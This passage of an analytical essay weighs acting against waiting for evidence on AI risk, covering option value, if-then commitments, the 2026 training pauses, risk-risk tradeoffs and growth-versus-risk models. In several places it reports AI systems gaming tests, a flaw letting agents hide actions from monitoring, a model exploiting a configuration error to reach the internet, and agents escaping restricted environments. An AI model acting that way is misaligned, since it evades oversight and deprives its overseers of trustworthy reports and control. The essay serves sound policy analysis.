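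Delay may also reduce one programme's benefit more than the other's. If a high *p* is associated with rapid progress in AI, Programme B could lose much of its effect while the funder waits. Suppose waiting reduces Programme A's benefit by 10 per cent and Programme B's by 30 per cent. With even odds and a perfect study, she would save ½ × 90 + ½ × 350 = 220 lives on average, fewer than if she had funded Programme B at once.

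### Evidence that is unreliable or never arrives

Real studies can point to the wrong value of *p*. The table shows what such a study is worth to the funder with even odds.

| Reliability of the study | Expected lives saved | Value of the study | Largest acceptable loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 255 | 0 | None |
| 90% | 276 | 21 | 7% |
| 95% | 288 | 33 | 11% |
| 100% | 300 | 45 | 15% |

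A study that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her, because she would choose Programme B whatever the result. If the study pointed to the lower value, the chance of the higher one would fall from 50 to 20 per cent, but Programme B would still save 108 lives on average.

A study that is 90 per cent reliable gives a result nine times as likely in one world as in the other. For the laboratory trial of AI help for novices, that ratio was about 1.5 at most. Four independent results of that strength, all supporting the lower value, would be just enough to make the funder switch to Programme A.

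The evidence may also never come. Suppose that each year of waiting reduces the benefit by 5 per cent. Waiting a year for a perfect study is then worthwhile only if the chance that it appears during that year is above about 30 per cent. If it doesn't appear, the case for waiting another year will look much as it did before, so the funder needs to decide in advance when she will stop waiting.

### Choices that cannot be undone

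Evidence is useful only to someone who can still act on it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this gives even people who don't mind risk a reason to be wary of irreversible choices. The usual example is a wild valley that a government could flood for a dam. If the government builds the dam and then learns that the valley was worth more, it cannot get the valley back, whereas if it waits and learns that the dam is worth more, it can still build it. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value".

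Some AI releases are like the dam. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, nobody can recall such a model after its release. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a new model is harmless and would save 100 lives through medical research, and a 10 per cent chance that criminals would use it to kill 500 people. The developer can release it now, or spend a year finding out which is true and lose a tenth of the benefit:

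- Release now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40
- Wait a year: 0.9 × 90 = 81

Waiting is clearly better. But if the developer could withdraw the model after 50 deaths instead of 500, releasing it now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, slightly more than waiting. A model that runs only on the developer's own computers is closer to this second case.

Option value can also count against precaution. A ban might lead researchers to leave the field and investors to cancel laboratories that nobody builds later. Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) mention that deregulating American airlines brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. This shows that regulation can be undone, but the United States had controlled air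 fares and routes for about forty years by then.

Doing nothing can close off choices as well. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue from the history of the internet that early technical decisions can persist long after people discover their risks. An official who wants to keep her options open therefore has to consider which step would be harder to reverse. A law that expires after two years unless the legislature renews it is easier to undo than the release of a model's weights.

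The funder may not have to wait. Suppose she pays for either programme in five yearly instalments, each buying a fifth of the effect, and she will learn *p* after the first. If she starts with Programme B and switches to Programme A if *p* is low, she saves an average of 51 lives in the first year and 240 over the other four, a total of 291. If she spent nothing in the first year, she would save only 240. If she can revise her choice, she therefore gets most of the benefit of the evidence without the delay.

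### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem with less freedom to change their minds. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called it the "evidence dilemma". Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared, or even make the risk impossible to reduce if AI's abilities improved suddenly. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. It also reports that AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

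Shah and colleagues offer a rule for deciding which risks to work on now:

1. For most risks, release the technology in stages, watch for harm and then tighten the safeguards. They call this "observe and mitigate".
2. If a single incident could significantly harm humanity, don't wait to observe one.
3. Among these severe risks, work now on those that could arise from improvements in AI that people can already foresee.
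4. Defer the rest until there is more evidence about the abilities they would require.

Google DeepMind works on preventing terrorists from misusing its models, and on the dangers of AI systems that do AI research in the way humans do. It defers work on the risk that a system might edit its own weights, and on the new dangers of a superintelligence far beyond human ability. Shah and colleagues reason that researchers can design a remedy much more easily once they know how an ability will arise, and that some worries will prove unfounded.

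One advantage of the rule is that people can use it without agreeing on *p*. It also includes a modest version of the argument from firmer evidence, since the most speculative threats have to wait. But it ranks severe risks only against one another, so the funder cannot use it to decide whether to prefer Programme A.

It also assumes that AI's abilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow steadily. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI systems take over much of the research. Shah and colleagues expect safety research to speed up too, but they concede that nobody can predict whether it will keep pace. If it doesn't, a deferred risk could arrive before researchers know how to address it.

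### Why warnings may come too late

Every year of police records adds to what people know about wrongful arrests, but a year without an AI catastrophe adds almost nothing to what they know about *p*. Only a catastrophe would settle the question. The chance of the whole period that *p* covers passing without one is 99.9 per cent in the safe world and 95 per cent in the dangerous one. That outcome would therefore lower Programme B's average only from 255 to 249 lives, and by then the answer would be of no use.

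Theory can sometimes replace observation, as it does with asteroids. Shah and colleagues mention that Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Nobody can yet do the same for AI.

Smaller incidents can serve as warnings, but people need time to respond to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. If people detect the problem late, they may not have time to use even a good remedy, and switching off the source may not reverse effects that have already spread to other systems. Automatic limits can save time because they act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem.

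Rapid progress shortens the time available for gathering evidence. One measure of this progress is the length of tasks that AI agents can reliably complete, judged by how long a human would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at about half an hour for some programming tasks, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. AISI estimated in May 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a year-long study may describe systems far behind those in use when it comes out.

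The measure has serious limits. It comes mostly from software tasks with a clear test of success, and real work is often messier. The estimate uses METR's tasks, and METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long.

### Tests, incident reports and outside evaluators

People have to look for evidence about a catastrophe, because passive waiting produces little. Developers already test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Shah and colleagues propose using these tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and preparing safeguards if forecasts suggest that later models will have it.

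This works only if a model that fails a test lacks the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A reassuring result is therefore less reliable than an alarming one. This matters to the funder with even odds, because she would switch to Programme A only if the evidence reassured her.

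Incident reporting finds problems that tests miss. Bommasani and colleagues recommend it because even well-designed safety rules will not prevent every accident, and existing regulators may be able to handle some of the problems it reveals. California and the European Union now have rules on reporting serious incidents, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to judge their effects. Reporting is most useful for dangers that cause small accidents before large ones.

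Outside evaluators can examine what a company would otherwise keep private. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes "embedded" evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

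A trial at OpenAI suggests that giving outside researchers access to AI companies is worthwhile. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks there in the summer and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. But the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it without letting them disclose the removal.

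The terms of later evaluation arrangements are still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

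Secrecy can make even a good evaluation useless to outsiders. Suppose an evaluation is 90 per cent reliable, but the company suppresses half the alarming results and the funder cannot tell when it has done so. If she hears of no alarm, the chance that *p* is 5 per cent is still 37 per cent, and Programme B would save about 190 lives on average. She would choose Programme B whether or not she heard of an alarm, so the value of the evaluation falls from 21 lives to nothing. Letting evaluators say that a company has removed something important would restore part of that value.

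### Commitments triggered by evidence

A company or government can also decide now what it will do if certain evidence appears, which is often called an "if-then" commitment. For example, a developer can commit to adding stricter security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated plans of this kind in 2025. OpenAI's plan requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until the model's safeguards meet a set standard.

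Such commitments are attractive because people with very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe can accept them. Anna, who puts it at 10 per cent, and Ben, who puts it at 0.1 per cent, could both agree to halt training if a model passes a certain test. Ben would expect the commitment to cause little disruption because he thinks no model will pass the test soon.

It is hard to choose what should trigger action. A harmful event may come too late, and a model may conceal what it can do during a test. In 2025 several developers used a more cautious trigger, under which weak evidence leads to more protection. They added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons.

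Companies also wrote these plans themselves and can change them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of the plans set no explicit numerical limits on risk, that few outsiders have checked whether companies comply, and that companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary promises. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without corresponding improvements in safety.

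### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its new model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments.

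On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay did not follow an incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

| | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
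| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned training run | Stronger isolation of agents and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Agents found unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model, and general release of new ones | At least six weeks for pretraining | Staff moved to safety work, and more than 18,000 vulnerabilities fixed |

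The companies learned something from the pauses because they used them to look for weaknesses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that agents in OpenAI's tests escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. Such discoveries help a company contain its current agents, but they are only weak evidence about *p*, because complex software has undiscovered flaws even in a safe world. The pauses were therefore closer to a small Programme B than to a study of whether one is needed. Most information about the results also comes from the companies. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs of the flaws they found in the summer.

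These pauses also differ from the waiting that critics of precaution recommend. When a government waits for evidence before it regulates, the possibly dangerous activity continues. A company that delays training while it collects evidence postpones the activity itself, which reduces the danger in the meantime.

It is unclear how much time the pauses gained. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay. Rivals can also continue, and Shah and colleagues warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less careful one races ahead. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones, although UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He says that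 Anthropic will extend the delay to pretraining if he is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Publishing the criteria for that decision would make this a conditional commitment that others could check.

Neither company favours stopping altogether. Amodei calls that "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Hours after his announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

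### Waiting while people are being harmed

The loss from delay is more certain when a harm is already happening. If a delay reduces each programme's effect by a tenth, Programme A saves ten fewer lives whatever *p* is. Programme B saves one fewer in expectation if *p* is 0.1 per cent and 50 fewer if it is 5 per cent. The funder can't calculate the expected loss from delaying Programme B without knowing *p*, which is what she is waiting to learn.

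A government that waits for more evidence may still be able to adopt the same remedy later, but the victims of documented harms often cannot recover what they lose. Kimberlee Williams will not get back her six months in jail, and better payroll data in 2028 will not give this year's graduates the first jobs they missed.

Funders can sometimes study a remedy without withholding it from everyone. A funder who is unsure whether new rules on face recognition prevent wrongful arrests could pay to introduce the rules in a randomly chosen half of the participating cities this year and in the rest next year. Comparing the two groups would show whether the rules work, and half of the cities would have their protection from the start. With an AI catastrophe, there may be no second group to compare, because a failure in one place could affect everyone.

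## What precaution itself costs

Delaying a remedy that works leads to deaths, and restricting AI can too if the restricted systems would have saved people. So far, the only loss counted against Programme B has been the 100 lives that the same money would have saved through Programme A. That is reasonable if Programme B is a research grant. If it is a restriction, the people who would have used the technology also lose its benefits.

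### Risk-risk tradeoffs

*Risk vs. Risk* (1995), by Graham and Wiener, gives the standard account of this problem. A policy aims to reduce a "target risk" but may create or increase "countervailing risks". *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, lists the four kinds of tradeoff they distinguish. The AI examples in this table are illustrations.

| Kind | The new danger | Who bears it | Possible example |
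|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same type | Same people | A limit on careful AI companies puts a careless one in the lead, so a catastrophe becomes likelier by another route |
| Risk substitution | Different type | Same people | A hospital drops AI to protect patients from its errors, and tired doctors miss more of their tumours |
| Risk transfer | Same type | Other people | A country bans dangerous experiments, and companies move them abroad |
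| Risk transformation | Different type | Other people | A city bans face recognition to prevent wrongful arrests, and police fail to catch some violent criminals |

Airbags are an example of such a tradeoff where both sides have been counted. According to American figures from 1997 cited in Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would have spared some of the children but saved fewer adults. A smarter airbag could save more children and more adults, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" improvement.

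Wiener considers it almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation did more good than harm, and he warns that some claims about tradeoffs are exaggerated. Workers who remove asbestos may get injured, for instance, but a rule requiring the removal adds only the danger beyond that of the jobs they would otherwise have done. Likewise, restricting an AI system deprives people only of the benefits it would have provided beyond those they have without it.

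Suppose Programme B is a restriction that gives up benefits worth 200 lives. The funder loses those lives as well as the 100 that Programme A would have saved, so Programme B is worth choosing only if:

10,000 × *p* > 100 + 200

The break-even probability rises from 1 to 3 per cent. If she thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 per cent, Programme B now saves 255 − 200 = 55 lives on average, and she should choose Programme A. This change is unrelated to the quality of the evidence for *p*.

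Graham and Wiener thought that regulators often overlook the risks their own rules create, especially when those risks fall on scattered people outside an agency's remit. For example, a woman whose cancer an AI system would have found does not know that a rule removed the system. But AI companies also lose money when governments restrict AI, and they can afford to publicise its benefits. Officials may therefore hear more about the downsides of precaution than Graham and Wiener would have expected.

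### Breast screening and driverless cars

Some benefits of AI are as well measured as any of the documented harms. One of the best examples comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the high-risk scans, and one read the rest.

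*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers, those that a screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

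Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced these results as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI (82 against 93), but the trial did not establish that AI reduces missed cancers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, so AI might reduce interval cancers by a third or increase them by almost a fifth. The trial did show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, which is what the researchers had set out to show.

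We also don't know how many lives the software saves. Sánchez points out that the trial's outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have appeared years later, and some might never have caused harm. Of the four claims needed to document a harm, MASAI provides very strong evidence for existence, causation and frequency, but the net size of the effect in lives is unknown. Swedish cancer organisations and the government funded the trial, so the result does not depend on company funding.

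There is more data on driverless cars, but it does not come from randomised trials. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with no one behind the wheel to human driving in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving an injury or an airbag deployment, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Kusano works for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data.

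Insurers have a stronger reason to get the figures right, since they pay for the crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than among human drivers. The reductions were almost as large when the comparison was with drivers of new cars with modern safety equipment. Waymo took part in that study too, with the insurer Swiss Re. The most independent result is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers found Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

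The Institute's researchers also identified a problem with comparing injuries, which they treated as impossible to adjust for. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimated the effect of this using fairly serious crashes. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the 28 per cent rose to 44, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. This matters less for counts of all crashes, such as the insurers' 68 per cent. But occupied cars may travel on different roads and at different times from empty ones, which could bias Jang's correction.

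Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by December 2025, which is still too few to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to have about two deaths over that distance. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 13 per cent of the time. The results also cover only one company in a few cities, and do not show that its competitors are as safe.

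Before most of this evidence existed, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would affect road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they modelled hundreds of possible futures, comparing allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional American deaths over several decades, and in none did it save a significant number of lives in the long run.

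Those results depended on assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how much use would improve them. The model is now mainly of historical interest, because Waymo's cars already seem much safer than human drivers. It was never a good guide to catastrophic risks, because slightly unsafe cars kill people a few at a time and engineers can correct the faults, while nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

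### What a limit on frontier AI would give up

A restriction on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, might affect neither benefit. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the program used in MASAI as a convolutional neural network, which recognises patterns in images. The program reads mammograms and cannot write software or plan an attack. Waymo's system drives cars. A law covering only the largest general models would not stop a hospital or a taxi company from using them.

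The line between general and narrow models isn't always clear. Engineers may use general models to build narrow ones, and a limit on the supply of chips could affect both. Jang used one of Anthropic's general models to sort thousands of crash reports by type. But a funder who counts missed breast cancers among the 200 lives has to explain how the restriction would cause those cancers to be missed.

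There is less evidence on general models in medicine. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model scored 92 per cent on its own. Newer models are much better, and doctors may have learned to use them well. But a limit on future models would leave today's models available, so the loss would be whatever later models could add.

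Even a measured benefit can bring an offsetting risk. In one trial of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A separate study looked at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after doctors began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom they found these growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, which may mean that the doctors had lost some of their skill. Sánchez treats this fall as a reason to investigate, since other things may have changed at the same time.

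The benefits that a ban on frontier AI could prevent are much larger but hypothetical, such as cures for most diseases or very rapid economic growth. Estimates of these benefits, like estimates of *p*, are judgments about unprecedented technology. Anyone who discounts *p* because it is poorly supported should discount these benefits too. If the funder halved the 200 lives for this reason, the break-even probability would fall from 3 per cent to 2 per cent.

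### Growth against existential risk

The economist Charles Jones has examined how much risk people should accept if AI might bring enormous benefits. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), society can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The calculation runs as follows:

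1. After *T* years, the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01*T*).
2. Survivors consume e^(0.1*T*) times as much as people do today.
3. Society chooses *T* to make the chance of survival multiplied by the value of life at that level of consumption as large as possible.
4. It should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because 10 per cent growth then only just compensates for a 1 per cent risk of death. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption today.

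The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists represent this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
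| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for great wealth. If γ is 2, a life of unlimited consumption is only a sixth better than an ordinary life today, so people shouldn't accept a single gamble with more than about a 14 per cent chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth. Economists often use values around 2, but nobody has observed how people value consumption 50 times higher than today's.

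Jones found that the conclusion changes again if AI also helps people live longer. Extra consumption adds less value as people get richer, but extra years of life do not lose value in this way, and they are also what extinction would take away. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1 per cent a year. Their expected remaining life is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. If AI halves their chance of dying, that rises to 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years. They would accept an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent in exchange, even if they became no richer.

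So the case for accepting a large risk depends heavily on a medical forecast. MASAI is evidence that AI can find more tumours, but halving all mortality is a far larger claim. The model also includes only two options, using AI or stopping, and no way of making it safer.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending the danger would justify. Governments' usual figures for the value of preventing a death imply that an average American would give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1 per cent risk of dying. If that risk were spread over 20 years, it would be worth spending about 5 per cent of income each year to remove it. In most of the cases Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income, or about $300 billion a year for the United States, even without counting future generations.

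The main uncertainty is how much the spending would achieve, which is also the weak point of Programme B. The two models are compatible, because a person can think both that the possible gains from AI justify some risk and that society should spend far more on reducing that risk.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delaying technological progress forfeits an immense number of possible future lives, but that extinction forfeits all of them. He concluded that a utilitarian who counts those lives equally should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He also noted that speed matters more to someone who counts only people already alive, since those people will soon die of other causes.

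His recent paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes up this second view. He compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would live for 1,400 years if a superintelligence abolished ageing. They would gain life expectancy by accepting any chance of death below:

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

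This changes Bostrom's emphasis but doesn't reverse his position, because he is asking what would be best for a different group. It also doesn't imply that society should hurry. Slightly under 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so even on these assumptions a year's delay would benefit existing people if it raised the chance of surviving the transition by about 1 per cent. Bostrom suggests that it may be best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, because safety work would achieve most during that pause.

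The 97 per cent depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only ten years to people's remaining 40, they should accept a risk of at most 20 per cent (1 − 40/50). Nobody has evidence that AI could abolish ageing. Still, these possible gains make it hard for a ban on AI to meet Rawls's condition that people care little about what they give up.

### Whether restraint backfires

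Some critics go further and argue that restricting AI would increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Careful developers might lose their lead to careless ones, or licensing might leave a few companies or governments with dangerous power. The second outcome could itself be an AI catastrophe, since that term includes the permanent disempowerment of a very large number of people.

Anthropic relied on the first of these arguments in February 2026, when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful companies stopped while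 others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

For this argument to work, several things have to be true, and people could check most of them:

- Rivals carry on at the same speed or faster. Their training and release dates before and after a pause would show whether they do. If they slowed down too, that would count against the argument.
- Rivals are less careful. Outside evaluators could compare companies' security and how often their agents misbehave. In 2026 both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real organisations' systems, so neither company can simply assume that the other is the careless one.
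- A careful company can use its lead to make others safer. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, two years after Anthropic issued the first such plan. This fits the claim, but governments had also been asking for these plans.
- The loss of the lead matters more than the safety work done during the pause.

The evidence so far is weak on every point. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence within hours, which we would not expect if the companies were simply racing. But a proposal is easy to make, and a pause of a few weeks is too short to show how rivals would react to a long one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in believing that it should not stop, so it would be better to get the evidence from somebody else.

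The argument is much stronger against one company's pause than against a law that covers all its competitors. A national law could still give developers abroad an advantage, and its size would depend on how far behind they were and whether their governments made similar rules. To test whether licensing concentrates power, one could count the companies able to train advanced models before and after it begins, and ask whether small developers leave because of the rules or because training has become too expensive. If a rule exempted small developers and their number held steady, the objection about concentrated power would be much weaker.

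In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they will argue in a later essay that restrictions would increase existential risk. Any such argument has the same problem they identify in forecasts of extinction, because there are no past catastrophes or reliable theory to base it on. A story about a careless rival may be plausible, but so are many stories about AI systems escaping control.

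Suppose Programme B in the running example could backfire, raising *p* by one part in a thousand instead of lowering it by the same amount as planned. If the chance of a backfire is *q*, the programme saves 10,000 × *p* × (1 − 2*q*) lives in expectation.

| Chance of backfire (*q*) | Break-even *p* with no lost benefits | Break-even *p* with 200 lives of lost benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 3% |
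| 10% | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| 25% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% or more | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

If *q* is 25 per cent, a restriction that also gives up 200 lives is not worthwhile anywhere in the funder's range. A critic therefore needs some basis for a figure like 25 per cent, but doesn't need to prove that restrictions usually backfire. The size of the backfire in this example is also proportional to *p*, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible has little reason to worry that a restriction will make one more likely, though they can still object to the lost benefits.

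### Restrictions aimed at present harms

Measures against documented harms need the same examination. A ban on police use of face recognition would prevent wrongful arrests that begin with a false match. It might also leave some crimes unsolved, or lead detectives to rely more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes.

New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition, but that number doesn't measure the loss from a ban. Police might have solved many of those cases anyway, and an arrest doesn't prove that they caught the right person. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare how many crimes police solve and how many innocent people they arrest in similar cities with and without a ban.

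Bans on face recognition can also move the activity elsewhere, and critics fear that limits on AI development would do the same. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, whose cities had banned the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. This evidence of displacement is stronger than any available for a pause in frontier AI. It does not show that the bans caused more wrongful arrests than they prevented.

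If Programme A had side effects that killed 30 people, it would save a net 70 lives instead of 100, and the break-even probability for the original Programme B would fall to 0.7 per cent. A funder who subtracts side effects only from Programme B will therefore be biased towards Programme A.

A narrower rule can sometimes prevent harm while keeping most of a technology's benefits. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest by agreeing that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or solely on a match and a witness picking that person from a line-up held straight afterwards. Detectives can still use the software to find suspects, but they need other evidence before making an arrest.
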